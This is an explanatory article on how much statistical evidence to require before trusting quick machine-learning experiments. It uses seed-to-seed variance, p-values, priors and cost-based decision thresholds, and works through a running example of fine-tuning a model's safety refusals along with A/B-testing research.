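# How much statistical evidence to demand before trusting a quick machine-learning experiment

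## Why the same experiment gives different numbers

A machine-learning experiment usually compares two versions of a model. The researcher changes one thing about the training, gives the old and new versions the same test, and compares the scores. When a full study would take weeks, researchers often try an idea first on a small model or a short test, to see quickly whether it deserves more work. Training takes a lot of computing time, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues observed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that researchers usually run experiments of this kind only once.

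Suppose a researcher wants a language model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. She fine-tunes it, meaning she trains the already trained model a little further on a smaller set of examples. With her current recipe, the model passes 70 of the 100 questions on a safety test. She changes the recipe and trains again, and the new model passes 76. She has done one training run for each version, where a run is one execution of a training or evaluation procedure from start to finish. She can now build on the change, repeat the experiment or drop the idea.

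Even if the change did nothing, the two models could score 70 and 76, because chance affects every stage from the start of training to the final count.

### Where chance enters

The first source of randomness is the starting values of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices instead (a method called LoRA), and some of these start out as random numbers. Training runs with different starting values tend to produce different final weights.

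The order of the training data also affects the result. Training works through the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch, so the effect of any batch depends on the ones before it. A single number, the training seed, normally fixes both the initial weights and the order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports experiments that used separate seeds for the weights and the order, and tried every combination of those seeds, to study the two effects separately.

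Hardware is a less obvious source of variation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, because 100.4 rounds down both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server that runs a language model processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that a user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get two different answers. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of this variation to changes in server load, which change the batch size, according to the programmer Willison (2025).

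The trained model then answers the questions, writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. At a temperature setting of zero, it always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures it picks at random, and the sampling seed determines the draws. Fraser and colleagues found that one fine-tuned model, given the same request for abuse of Asian students, refused and scolded the user on one occasion and wrote the abuse on another. They also repeated the fine-tuning with new seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a wider gap than the six points in the example.

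The choice of questions is also a matter of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that the test's makers could have written. The researcher wants to know how the model would do on that population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines one model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, this result doesn't show that the second is better, because the number right varies with a standard deviation of about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another. Both versions in the running example answer the same questions, which removes some of this variation but not all of it, because another hundred questions might happen to suit the old version.

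Prompt wording has a similar effect. There are many equally good ways to phrase the instructions around a question, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the choice among them as a source of variance, in addition to the questions themselves.

The last source of variation is the grader, which on many safety tests is another language model. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), a study of tissue-image classifiers, kept the model and its explanations fixed and had a language model judge them ten times. The judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.05. When a second language model also rephrased the explanations each time, the standard deviation rose to 0.09, about the same as between training seeds. Much of the apparent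 difference between trained models was noise from the two language models used to score them. Using a different grader can also change the result. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a second judge left one comparison between two models almost unchanged and reversed the order in another.

### The terms, with numbers

Suppose the researcher trains the old version four more times, changing only the training seed each time, and the five models score 70, 65, 71, 71 and 73. These scores are invented to show what the basic terms mean.

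| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (SD) | The typical distance of single scores from their mean | The five scores have a mean of 70 and an SD of 3 points. Since only the seed differs, this is the run-to-run SD. |
| Standard error | The SD of an estimate over hypothetical repetitions of the study | For the mean of five runs it is 3/√5, or 1.3 points. For the gap between two single runs it is 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. |
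| Effect size | How large the true difference is | If endless runs of the two versions would average 70 and 73, the effect size is 3 points, whatever one pair of runs shows. |
| Confidence interval | A range computed so that, over many studies, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95% | For the observed gap it is 6 ± 1.96 × 4.2, or roughly −2 to +14 points. |
| False positive rate | The chance that a change with no real effect passes the test | The rule "keep any change that gains at least 6 points in one pair of runs" lets through about 8% of useless changes. |
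| Power | The chance that a real effect of a stated size passes the test | The same rule keeps a change truly worth 6 points half the time, and one worth 3 points about a quarter of the time. |

The calculation assumes that the SD is 3, that it is the same for both versions, and that scores follow a bell curve. Five runs are too few to establish any of this. The interval also covers only the variation between training runs on these 100 questions, and not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual formula understates that uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

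### What a p-value says

Researchers often summarize a comparison with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the change had no effect and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. With the numbers above, two runs of equally good versions would differ by 6 points or more in either direction about 16% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.16. Many fields conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

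The p-value of 0.16 is calculated by assuming that the change does nothing, so it is not the probability that the change does nothing. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misreading first among 25 misinterpretations. How likely a promising change is to be real depends on how many of the changes being tried are real. Suppose a researcher tries 100 ideas, of which 10 are truly worth 6 points and 90 are worth nothing. The six-point rule in the table will keep about 5 of the good ideas and 7 of the useless ones, so more than half of the ideas kept will be worthless, although the false positive rate is only 8%.

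A large p-value does not prove that an effect is absent. The interval from −2 to +14 includes zero, but it also includes gains that any safety researcher would welcome. A big enough study will produce a small p-value even for a trivial difference, so a small value does not show that an effect is important. "Significant" results also fail to repeat more often than people expect. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, one will find it and the other will miss it about a third of the time.

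*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found these misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training. In 2016, the American Statistical Association warned against basing decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, as Retraction Watch reported that year in *We're using a common statistical test all wrong*. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* later defended p-values as worth keeping when properly applied and interpreted.

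### Errors that repetition does not cure

Everything so far concerns random error, which pushes the score up in one run and down in the next. Averaging reduces this error, so the mean of nine runs has a third of the standard error of a single run. But averaging only reduces error from things the researcher varies between runs. If she trains nine models and tests them all on the same 100 questions, with one prompt and one grader, the error from the choice of questions affects all nine scores and stays in the average.

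Systematic error shifts every run in the same direction, so more runs only make the wrong number look more precise. It can come from a bug, a prompt that suits one version better than the other, or an untuned baseline. If the researcher tried ten learning rates (the size of each training step) for the new recipe and left the old one on its default, the six-point difference may come from the learning rate, and it will reappear however often she repeats the comparison. Fraser and colleagues describe a subtler case. When someone fine-tunes on two datasets of different sizes, with the same batch size and number of passes, the model trained on the larger dataset also gets more training steps, so they cannot tell whether the data or the extra steps made the difference.

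Consistency across many models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and found a loss of 3 points on commonsense questions in all 12 of the fine-tuned versions they compared, apparently because the models had forgotten old skills. When they asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Their original way of eliciting answers had caused the deficit, so a thirteenth model would very probably have shown it too. Seryakov, who worked as a particle physicist at CERN, says in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* that AI papers very often leave out this kind of uncertainty, and he knows of no universal remedy beyond rigorously testing one's assumptions.

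### Two ways to go wrong

A quick experiment can lead a researcher to waste time and compute on follow-up work about an effect that is not real. For several weeks, Kirouane and Petrocheilos attributed their disappointing accuracy scores to a fault in the training data, and they built five more datasets to fix it. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and the score changed by more than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

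An error bar can still mislead if it covers the wrong source of variation. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. With a single training seed, its errors on 1,000 questions fell from 49 to 39 to 35 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,348 to 2,600 examples. The 95% interval for the first drop excluded zero, but it accounted for the choice of questions and not for variation between training runs. When they retrained with three new seeds per size, the average number of errors was between 39.7 and 40.7 at every size. They add that three seeds per size can rule out only large effects, so more data may still help a little.

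The opposite mistake, dropping an idea that works, is harder to notice because nobody goes on to work with a dropped idea. With the run-to-run SD of 3 from the table, a change truly worth 6 points would score no better than the old version in about one pair of runs out of thirteen, and would show a gain of less than 3 points in about one out of four. Systematic error can also hide a real gain. In the Greek experiments, one of the fine-tuned models at first appeared to have become worse at grammar, but a bug had put a stray marker in front of its answers and the grader had marked them wrong for it. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos fixed the bug, the results showed an improvement, from 32 of 57 answers correct before fine-tuning to 40 of 58 after it.

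With a fixed number of runs, reducing the chance of one mistake raises the chance of the other. If the researcher in the example demands a gain of 10 points instead of 6, her false positive rate drops from 8% to about 1%, but her chance of keeping a change truly worth 6 points drops from 50% to 17%. More runs would improve both figures but take more time and compute.

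## Setting the standard from the cost of being wrong

Whether the researcher should require a gain of 6 points or 10 depends on what she will do next. If she will spend three weeks building on the new recipe, a false result could waste that time. If she will only leave the change on in tomorrow's experiment, a false result does little harm, and a strict test would mostly make her throw away good ideas.

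*In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014), a blog post, contrasts two extreme cases: testing a drug and running an A/B test, which shows two versions of a website to different users. A drug company that wrongly believes in its product may sell a drug that does not work and causes hallucinations. It has probably tried a hundred other drugs first, so any one success is suspect. A company that wrongly picks the bigger sign-up button is left with the wrong button and a little extra code. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the gain from a real success, the harm from a false one and the chance of success before the test.

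### The probability that a positive result is real

The prior is the chance that a change works, estimated before anyone tests it. Suppose the prior is 10%, so that 100 of 1,000 changes work and 900 do nothing. Experiments with 80% power pass 80 of the 100 that work. If their false positive rate is 5%, they also pass 45 of the 900 that do nothing. Of the 125 changes that pass, 80 work, or 64%.

A quick experiment usually has worse error rates than that. With 30% power and a false positive rate of 20%, it passes 30 of the changes that work and 180 of those that don't, so only 14% of the positive results are real. The researcher believed 10% before she ran the experiment, so a positive result has told her very little. The general formula is:

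probability real = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false positive rate)

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used this calculation to argue that most positive findings in medical research were wrong. His formula uses R, the number of true hypotheses a field tests for each false one, which is 1/9 in both examples above. With α for the false positive rate and 1 − β for the power, the probability that a positive result is true is (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α), which exceeds one half only if (1 − β)R is larger than α. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out a shorter form, in which the odds after a positive result are the odds before the study multiplied by the power divided by the false positive rate. That ratio of power to false positive rate is 16 for the better experiment above and 1.5 for the worse one.

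Passing the six-point rule from the running example multiplies the odds by a little over 6, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 41%.

A small p-value can't make up for low power and a low prior. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, examined a published test in which 12 of 75 visitors to a new web page made a purchase or signed up, against 3 of 82 on the old page. The p-value was 0.009 and the apparent improvement was 337%, but they had worked on tens of thousands of such tests and had never seen an effect close to that size. With so few visitors, the test had about 3% power to detect a 10% improvement, an effect size they considered generous. They calculated that even if a third of such ideas worked, a significant result from a test this weak would be false 63% of the time.

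Ioannidis added a term for bias, which covers any flaw in design, analysis or reporting that produces a positive result where there should be none. Tuning the new recipe while leaving the old one on its defaults is a bias of this kind. If bias lets through one in ten of the experiments that should fail, the 64% in the first example drops to 39%. He estimated that a positive result is true about 85% of the time in a well-run, adequately powered randomized trial of a treatment with a 50% prior, and about a quarter of the time in a small early-phase trial. In a search through 100,000 gene variants, ten of which affect a disease, a significant result at 60% power makes a variant about 12 times as likely to be one of the ten, but that probability is still only about 1 in 800.

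Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but objected that his model doesn't allow any study to provide more than modest evidence, which makes the proof partly circular. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his formulas accept any false positive rate, and that the findings in his own examples have anywhere from a 0.1% to an 85% chance of being true. They disagreed about which numbers describe medical research, so someone who puts in numbers for her own experiments can use the formula regardless of who was right.

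The model also sorts hypotheses into true and false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* describes. This is a bigger problem for machine learning, because hardly any change to training has an effect of exactly zero. To use the formula, the researcher has to decide how large an effect would be worth having and count anything smaller, such as a gain of a fifth of a point, as useless.

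### When to build on a result

Call the probability that the effect is real P. Let G be the net gain if it is real, after paying for the follow-up work, and L the follow-up cost, the time and compute she wastes if it isn't. Building on the result is worth P × G − (1 − P) × L on average, and dropping the idea is worth nothing. So she should proceed when

P > L / (G + L)

Suppose G is 30 researcher-days. If a false result would waste 15 days, she needs P to be above 15/45, or 33%. If it would waste one day, about 3% is enough. When a false result would waste as much time as a real one would gain, she needs P to be above 50%. Only the ratio of L to G matters, so she doesn't need to know either exactly.

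Other fields use the same rule. *Reliably determining which genes have a high posterior probability of differential expression* assigns a loss to each false discovery and each missed one, then derives a probability cutoff that depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

### What one repeat is worth

She can also repeat the experiment and proceed only if the effect shows up again. In this example, P = 0.4, close to the 41% above, and G = 30 days. The repeat takes one day and has 80% power and a 10% false positive rate.

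If L is 15 days, proceeding at once is worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 15 = 3 days. If she repeats the experiment first, she keeps a real effect 80% of the time, which is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 30 = 9.6 days. A useless change still gets through 10% of the time, which loses 0.6 × 0.1 × 15 = 0.9 days. Subtracting the day spent on the repeat leaves 7.7 days, more than twice the value of proceeding at once.

| Follow-up cost L | P needed to proceed | Proceed at once | Repeat first |
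|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 11.4 days | 8.5 days |
| 6.3 days | 17% | 8.2 days | 8.2 days |
| 15 days | 33% | 3.0 days | 7.7 days |
| 30 days | 50% | −6.0 days | 6.8 days |

The repeat takes one day. It also misses one real effect in five, which loses another 0.4 × 0.2 × 30 = 2.4 days on average, for a total of 3.4 days. In return, it stops 90% of the useless changes, which saves an average of 0.6 × 0.9 × L = 0.54 × L days, where L is the number of days lost to each useless change that gets through. The loss equals the saving when 3.4 = 0.54 × L, so L is about 6.3 days.

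When L is one day, she should skip the repeat because its result can't change her decision. A change that passes the repeat goes from 40% to 84% likely to be real, and one that fails drops to 13%. She needs only 3% to proceed, so she should build on the change either way. This holds whenever L is below about 4.4 days.

The jump from 40% to 84% is why repetition helps so much when mistakes have serious consequences. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that findings that survive repetition are more likely to be true. They also cite a genetics survey that suggests few findings survive. Of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases studied at least three times, only six held up consistently.

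In the running example, a repeat this good takes more than one new pair of runs. With a run-to-run SD of 3 points, two new runs of each version nearly meet the standard. If she requires an average gain of at least 3.8 points, the false positive rate is 10% and the power to detect a six-point effect is 76%. One new pair at the same false positive rate would have only 55% power.

### Why 5% suits neither case

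The six-point gain has a p-value of 0.16, or 0.08 if the researcher counts only differences in favor of the new version. Both are above 0.05, so a researcher who follows the 5% convention drops the idea whether L is one day or 15. She gives up 11.4 days of expected value in the first case and 7.7 in the second.

Suppose she instead kept only gains of 7 points or more, a rule with a false positive rate of 5%. With the same 10% prior, about 48% of the results that pass would be real. When L is 15 days, proceeding on one of them is worth about 6.5 days and repeating the experiment first is worth about 9.7, so a "significant" result still isn't good enough to build on.

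If she had only one pair of runs and no chance to repeat them, she could calculate the best cutoff. She should proceed when the observed gain makes P larger than L/(G + L). If a real change is worth 6 points and the difference between two runs has a standard error of 4.2, the cutoff is 3 + 3 × ln[(1 − prior)/prior × L/G] points.

| Prior | Follow-up cost L | Smallest gain to act on | False positive rate |
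|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 days | 11.3 points | 0.4% |
| 10% | 15 days | 7.5 points | 4% |
| 30% | 15 days | 3.5 points | 21% |
| 10% | 1 day | −0.6 points | 56% |

In the second row the best false positive rate is close to 5%, but a different prior or follow-up cost would change it a lot. In the last row, her best choice is to go ahead even if the new version scores half a point worse, because she risks one day to gain thirty, and a small loss in one noisy comparison is weak evidence against the idea.

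Companies that estimated the best threshold from their own data also got values far from the conventional 0.05. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, fitted a distribution of true effects to the tests eBay ran in 2016. For a typical test, revenue was highest if the company adopted every change with a one-sided p-value below 0.45. The average change had almost no effect on revenue, and a bad change lost no more than a good one of the same size gained, so even a result slightly above zero was worth acting on. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, also estimated thresholds well above 0.05 from Netflix's experiments, assuming that experiments and changes have no other costs. They also proved that for any prior, and any payoff that rises with the size of the effect, some p-value threshold gives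 the best decisions, so a team can keep its existing software and change only the threshold. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) reported that the 5% rule was "far from optimal" for Amazon's supply chain.

A strict threshold is still appropriate in some cases. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, showed that the best threshold can be much stricter than 5% when the average idea does harm and the experiment is noisy. Goldberg and Johndrow also partly defend 0.05, because teams often retest new variants of a failed idea until one passes, and a strict threshold compensates for some of that. According to a note Kohavi added to his paper, Airbnb's search team used a threshold of 0.01, repeated any experiment with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10, and in effect dropped ideas with higher p-values.

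### When the next step can be undone or tests the effect

L is what the researcher loses before she finds out that she was wrong. If the change is one line in a configuration file that she can revert without redoing other work, L may be an hour. If she plans to generate a large training set with the new model, L is all the time and compute spent generating it.

The next step may itself reveal the mistake. Suppose the 15 days of follow-up work begin with an experiment that she needs anyway and that includes the old recipe for comparison. If that first day gives her the same information as the repeat, she can start at once and stop if the effect doesn't appear. This is worth 8.1 days, against 7.7 for a separate repeat, because the check adds no extra day when the work goes ahead.

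The arrangement depends on later experiments comparing the new recipe with the old one. If the gain was never real and every later experiment uses the new recipe, the follow-up work won't reveal the mistake, and L will keep growing.

### If the prior and the payoffs are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows P, G or L. The researcher made them up, so the calculation may look more precise than it is. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains how to choose a threshold that minimizes expected cost, but also accepts aiming for few false positives as a reasonable alternative to estimating the harm they cause.

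One way to judge the objection is to change the guesses and see when the decision changes. The researcher can be badly wrong about any one of them and still make the right choice. With L at 15 days and the other inputs as before, repeating first is best for any P between 10% and 64%. If P stays at 40%, repeating first is best for any G between 6 and 89 days. It also beats proceeding at once as long as the repeat has more than about 41% power, so even one new pair of runs would be enough. With L at one day, proceeding at once is best for any P above 3%.

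A P of 0.4 is too high for the result she actually got. It is the average for all gains of 6 points or more, and a gain of exactly 6 is weaker evidence than most of those. Her result is 2.7 times as likely to come from a six-point improvement as from a useless change, which gives a P of 0.23. At that value, with L at 15 days, proceeding at once would lose her 4.6 days on average, while repeating first would still gain her 3.4. With L at one day, she should still proceed at once.

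The decision is most sensitive to the guesses near the break-even point, where a wrong choice loses little time. At L = 8 days, proceeding is worth 7.2 days and repeating 8.1, so the wrong choice loses only 0.9 days. Several errors in the same direction are more serious. If P is really 20% and G only 15 days, with L still at 15, repeating is worth 0.2 days and she might as well drop the idea.

She can also replace some guesses with records of past experiments. Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates for website experiments, which range from 8% for Airbnb's search to 33% at Microsoft, with Netflix at 10% and Microsoft's search engine Bing at 15%. With 80% power and the usual threshold, these rates imply that between 6% and 26% of apparent successes are false. With 20% power, between 20% and 59% are false. The rates come from mature websites, so a language-model team would need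 its own.

A log of past experiments is enough for a rough estimate of the prior, provided it includes the failures. The estimate is (pass rate − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate), where the pass rate is the share of past ideas that passed. If 12 of 100 earlier ideas passed the six-point rule, which has a false positive rate of 8% and power of 50%, the estimated prior is (12 − 8)/(50 − 8), or about 10%. Chance could easily have made the pass rate 6 percentage points higher or lower, so the true prior might be anywhere from zero to about 25%. Even this rough estimate is useful in the 15-day case, because repeating first is the best choice for any prior between about 2% and 22%.

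Someone with no records can use minimax regret, which needs no prior. It means choosing the plan whose worst possible shortfall, compared with the best decision in hindsight, is smallest. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues compared the options for an imaginary firm with 1,000 business units, where the average idea lowers revenue by 5% and testing an idea on every unit costs 1% of revenue. The best plan that uses the prior tests 110 units and earns 0.16% of revenue. The minimax regret plan tests 187 and earns 0.11%. A conventional calculation, which aims for 80% power at a 5% threshold, calls for 890 units and loses about 0.5%. They note that with other numbers the conventional calculation could give too few units instead.

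### Many small experiments or a few large ones

A researcher with more ideas than she can test properly has to decide how to divide her runs among them. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) argues that a few large experiments are best when gains come mostly from typical ideas, but that trying more ideas with less data on each is better when gains come mostly from rare, unpredictable successes.

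With a run-to-run SD of 3, a change truly worth 25 points would be about six standard errors above zero in a single pair of runs. More runs would hardly help the researcher find it, and she could use them to test other ideas. A change worth 2 points is less than half a standard error, so a single pair would not reveal it. If all the good ideas are worth about 2 points, testing many ideas with only a few runs each will find none of them.

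*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft, gives the model in full. A firm has a stock of ideas and a fixed number of users to test them on. The true value of each idea comes from a distribution that the firm can estimate from past experiments, and a test on n users measures that value plus a random error with variance σ²/n. The firm then adopts every idea whose expected value, given that distribution and the test result, is above zero. The distribution has fat tails if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In the model, the chance that an idea is worth more than x falls roughly as 1/xᵏ for large x, so a smaller k means more big successes.

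When k is below 3, the first few users assigned to an idea are the most valuable, and the firm should test every idea. When k is above 3, a little data is almost worthless because it is too noisy to overturn the prior, so a firm with few users should pick some of its ideas and assign all its users to those.

Small experiments need a higher bar for each result. To explain the number 3, Azevedo and colleagues imagine a startup that runs many rough tests and adopts only ideas whose measured gain is at least five standard errors. The startup misses most modest improvements, but these add little to the total when the tails are fat. This approach does not justify running many quick experiments and keeping whatever scored slightly better.

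They then estimated k from 1,466 experiments at Bing, which averaged about 20 million users each. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, k was about 1.15, far below the threshold. They calculated that an experiment with one million users would deliver 75% of the value of one with 20 million, and that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the overall gain by about 18%. But for two measures of long-term use, k was close to 4, which favors large experiments, even though the product was the same.

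The model assumes that gains add up, that experiments require no resource except users, that errors follow a bell curve, and that the firm plans all its tests at once. The result for small experiments also assumes that the average idea does harm. Several of these assumptions fit model training badly. Two changes to a fine-tuning recipe may fix the same failures, so that the second adds nothing, and each new idea takes time to program before it can be tested. A researcher can also look at early results before deciding which ideas get more runs. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing figures to newer products or other fields, where researchers would have to estimate the tails again.

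The tails are hard to estimate because a broken experiment can also produce an enormous score, and a few of those are enough to make the tails look fat. Azevedo and colleagues therefore threw out every experiment that showed signs of a technical fault. Kohavi and colleagues recommend the same suspicion toward single results, and cite Twyman's law, a rule of thumb that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. If the new recipe had raised the safety score by 25 points, the researcher should have looked for a bug first.

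## Measuring the variation between training runs

Most of the calculations above assume a run-to-run SD of 3 points. To find the real figure, the researcher can train the old version several more times with new seeds. Only the seed changes between these runs, so their scores show how much two runs can differ when there is no effect.

### Rerunning the baseline

She keeps the data, settings, test questions and grader the same and gives each run a new training seed. If n runs have a mean score of m, then

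SD = √[ Σ(score − m)² / (n − 1) ]

For the five scores in the running example (70, 65, 71, 71 and 73), the squared distances from the mean of 70 add up to 36. Dividing by 4 gives 9, so the SD is 3.

The gap between two runs has an SD √2 times that of a single run, or 4.2 points in the example. On a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.96 SDs from the center, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8, so two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 2.8 run-to-run SDs 5% of the time. In the example, the new version gained 6 points, which is less than this limit of 8.3.

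The seed has to control every random choice in training, which is easy to get wrong. In the experiments behind *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), new seeds changed a vision-language model's initial weights but not the order of its training data. The paper acknowledges that the standard deviations it reports, between 0.001 and 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, are therefore only a lower bound on the variation between runs. Setting the seed again just before training starts fixes the problem and takes one extra line of code.

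She can also repeat one run with the same seed, so that any difference must come from the hardware or software. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of how to choose among a language model's candidate answers, such a repeat changed the average score by 0.001. Changing the seed for the order of the training data gave an SD of 0.0054, about five times as much.

Thomas's blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* describes the whole procedure on a small budget. He trained a language model with 163 million parameters and then tried a series of changes, with one run for each. Six changes reduced the loss (a measure of prediction error) by between 0.013 and 0.09. He then trained seven more models, at more than $50 a run, to measure the noise. Two of them repeated the baseline with a completely new seed. The original and these two had losses of 3.692, 3.673 and 3.654, which gives an SD of 0.019.

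His original baseline happened to be the worst of the three, so every change looked 0.019 better than it would have against the average baseline. Two of the six improvements disappear when the comparison uses the average.

### How well a few runs measure the SD

Three scores can easily land close together by luck, leading a researcher to think her experiment is much more precise than it is. If scores follow a bell curve, (n − 1) × (measured SD)² / (true SD)² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of seeds and SD is the standard deviation. The resulting 95% confidence interval for the true SD runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured SD with 3 seeds, 0.60 to 2.9 times with 5, and 0.69 to 1.8 times with 10.

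The test for a gain also has to allow for this uncertainty. The table shows the effect when the measured SD is 3 points and the researcher compares one new run with the mean of all the old ones.

| Runs of the old version | 95% interval for the true SD | Gain needed to pass at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 19 points | 14.9 points |
| 5 | 1.8 to 8.6 points | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 2.1 to 5.5 points | 7.1 points |
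| Unlimited | exactly 3 points | 5.9 points |

The last column is t × SD × √(1 + 1/n), where t replaces the usual 1.96 and is larger when the SD comes from few runs (4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five). The six-point gain would just pass if she knew the old version's average and SD exactly, but it fails if she estimates them from five or even ten runs. The 2.8 rule is a quick screen, accurate only when the SD comes from many runs. Even Thomas's best change fails the stricter test, because it beat the average baseline by 0.071 and needed 0.094.

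Comparing two SDs is even harder. Thomas also trained models that shared initial weights and differed only in the later random choices. Their losses varied about half as much as when the initial weights changed too, and he concluded that the initial weights cause most of the variation. But each group had only three runs, so even if the two groups had the same true SD, a ratio at least that large would turn up roughly a quarter of the time.

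### Borrowing an SD from earlier experiments

A researcher who has already run similar experiments with several seeds each can combine their SDs instead of running the baseline ten times. She takes a weighted average of the squared SDs, weighting each by its experiment's number of runs minus one, and then takes the square root. Each SD is measured around its own experiment's mean, so it doesn't matter if one recipe scored 60 and another 75. Four past experiments with three seeds each give as much information about the SD as nine runs of a single recipe.

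Borrowing the SD from past experiments only works if their variation was similar. They should use the same base model and test, about the same amount of training, and score in a similar range, since scores near 0 or 100 have less room to vary. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. The SD of its accuracy was 0.56 percentage points after 4 passes through the data, 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64. Using the SD from the longest training to judge the shortest would set the limit almost four times too low.

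The amount of training data also affects the variation between runs. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts a vision-language model to find objects in specialized images, using only ten labeled images per subject. Scores varied by 20–28% from seed to seed. The paper advises treating differences below about one point on its 100-point accuracy scale as ties. That threshold may be too low, because if the percentages are relative to the score, a subject with a score of 14 would vary by 3 or 4 points.

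Checking a borrowed standard deviation (SD) takes only one new run of the old version. If the new result differs from the previous run's by more than 2.8 borrowed SDs, something about the setup has probably changed, and the researcher should measure the SD again.

### A seed check that overturned five conclusions

Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked how much their scores varied between training seeds only after spending weeks interpreting their Greek results. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family three times, using the same recipe with a different seed each time. The 1,000 test questions stayed the same and the temperature was zero, so the differences in score came from training alone. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

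The best and worst runs were 7.7 points apart, while the largest effect the researchers had been trying to explain was 6.3 points. This check invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They said it took one additional training run, although three seeds would require two.

The three runs had an SD of 4.4 points, but with so few runs, the 95% interval for the SD was 2.3 to 27.7. With an SD of 4.4, two single runs would have to differ by 12.2 points to pass the 2.8 rule. With an SD of 2.3, they would still have to differ by 6.4 points, slightly more than the largest effect, so even that effect would fail the rule at any SD in the interval.

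They would not have detected the variation between training runs from the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of questions. They estimated that error bar at ±3.4 points for a test of this size, so a six-point difference could have looked convincing.

Two other measures hardly changed between the same three runs. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. The model before fine-tuning had used 1,010 words, so the effect on length was about 80 run-to-run SDs, and one run would have been enough to find it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that the language measure was already at its maximum and could hardly vary, so the length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format varied widely, at 10%, 41% and 3%, and was highest in the run with the lowest accuracy.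 Each measure therefore needs its own SD, even when all the measures come from the same models.

The seed check showed only that single runs could not establish whether the changes worked, so the changes may still have been useful. The researchers had better evidence on one claim. They had predicted that 15,607 training examples selected for the quality of their reasoning would beat a random selection by more than 2 points. Training on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, and training on the random ones gave 69.0.

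### How many runs each version needs

With n runs of each version, the difference between their means has a standard error of SD × √(2/n). To pass a test at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. A true effect will pass 80% of the time if it lies another 0.84 standard errors above that cutoff, or 2.80 in total. Setting the effect equal to 2.80 × SD × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

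n = 2 × 2.80² × (SD/effect)² ≈ 16 × (SD/effect)²

The sample-size formula assumes that the researcher already knows the SD. If she has to estimate it from the same runs, she should add about one run per version (1.96²/4, or 0.96). For a six-point effect and an SD of 3, the formula gives 3.9 runs per version, and the correction raises that to about 5. Power is about 79% with five runs of each version and about 65% with four.

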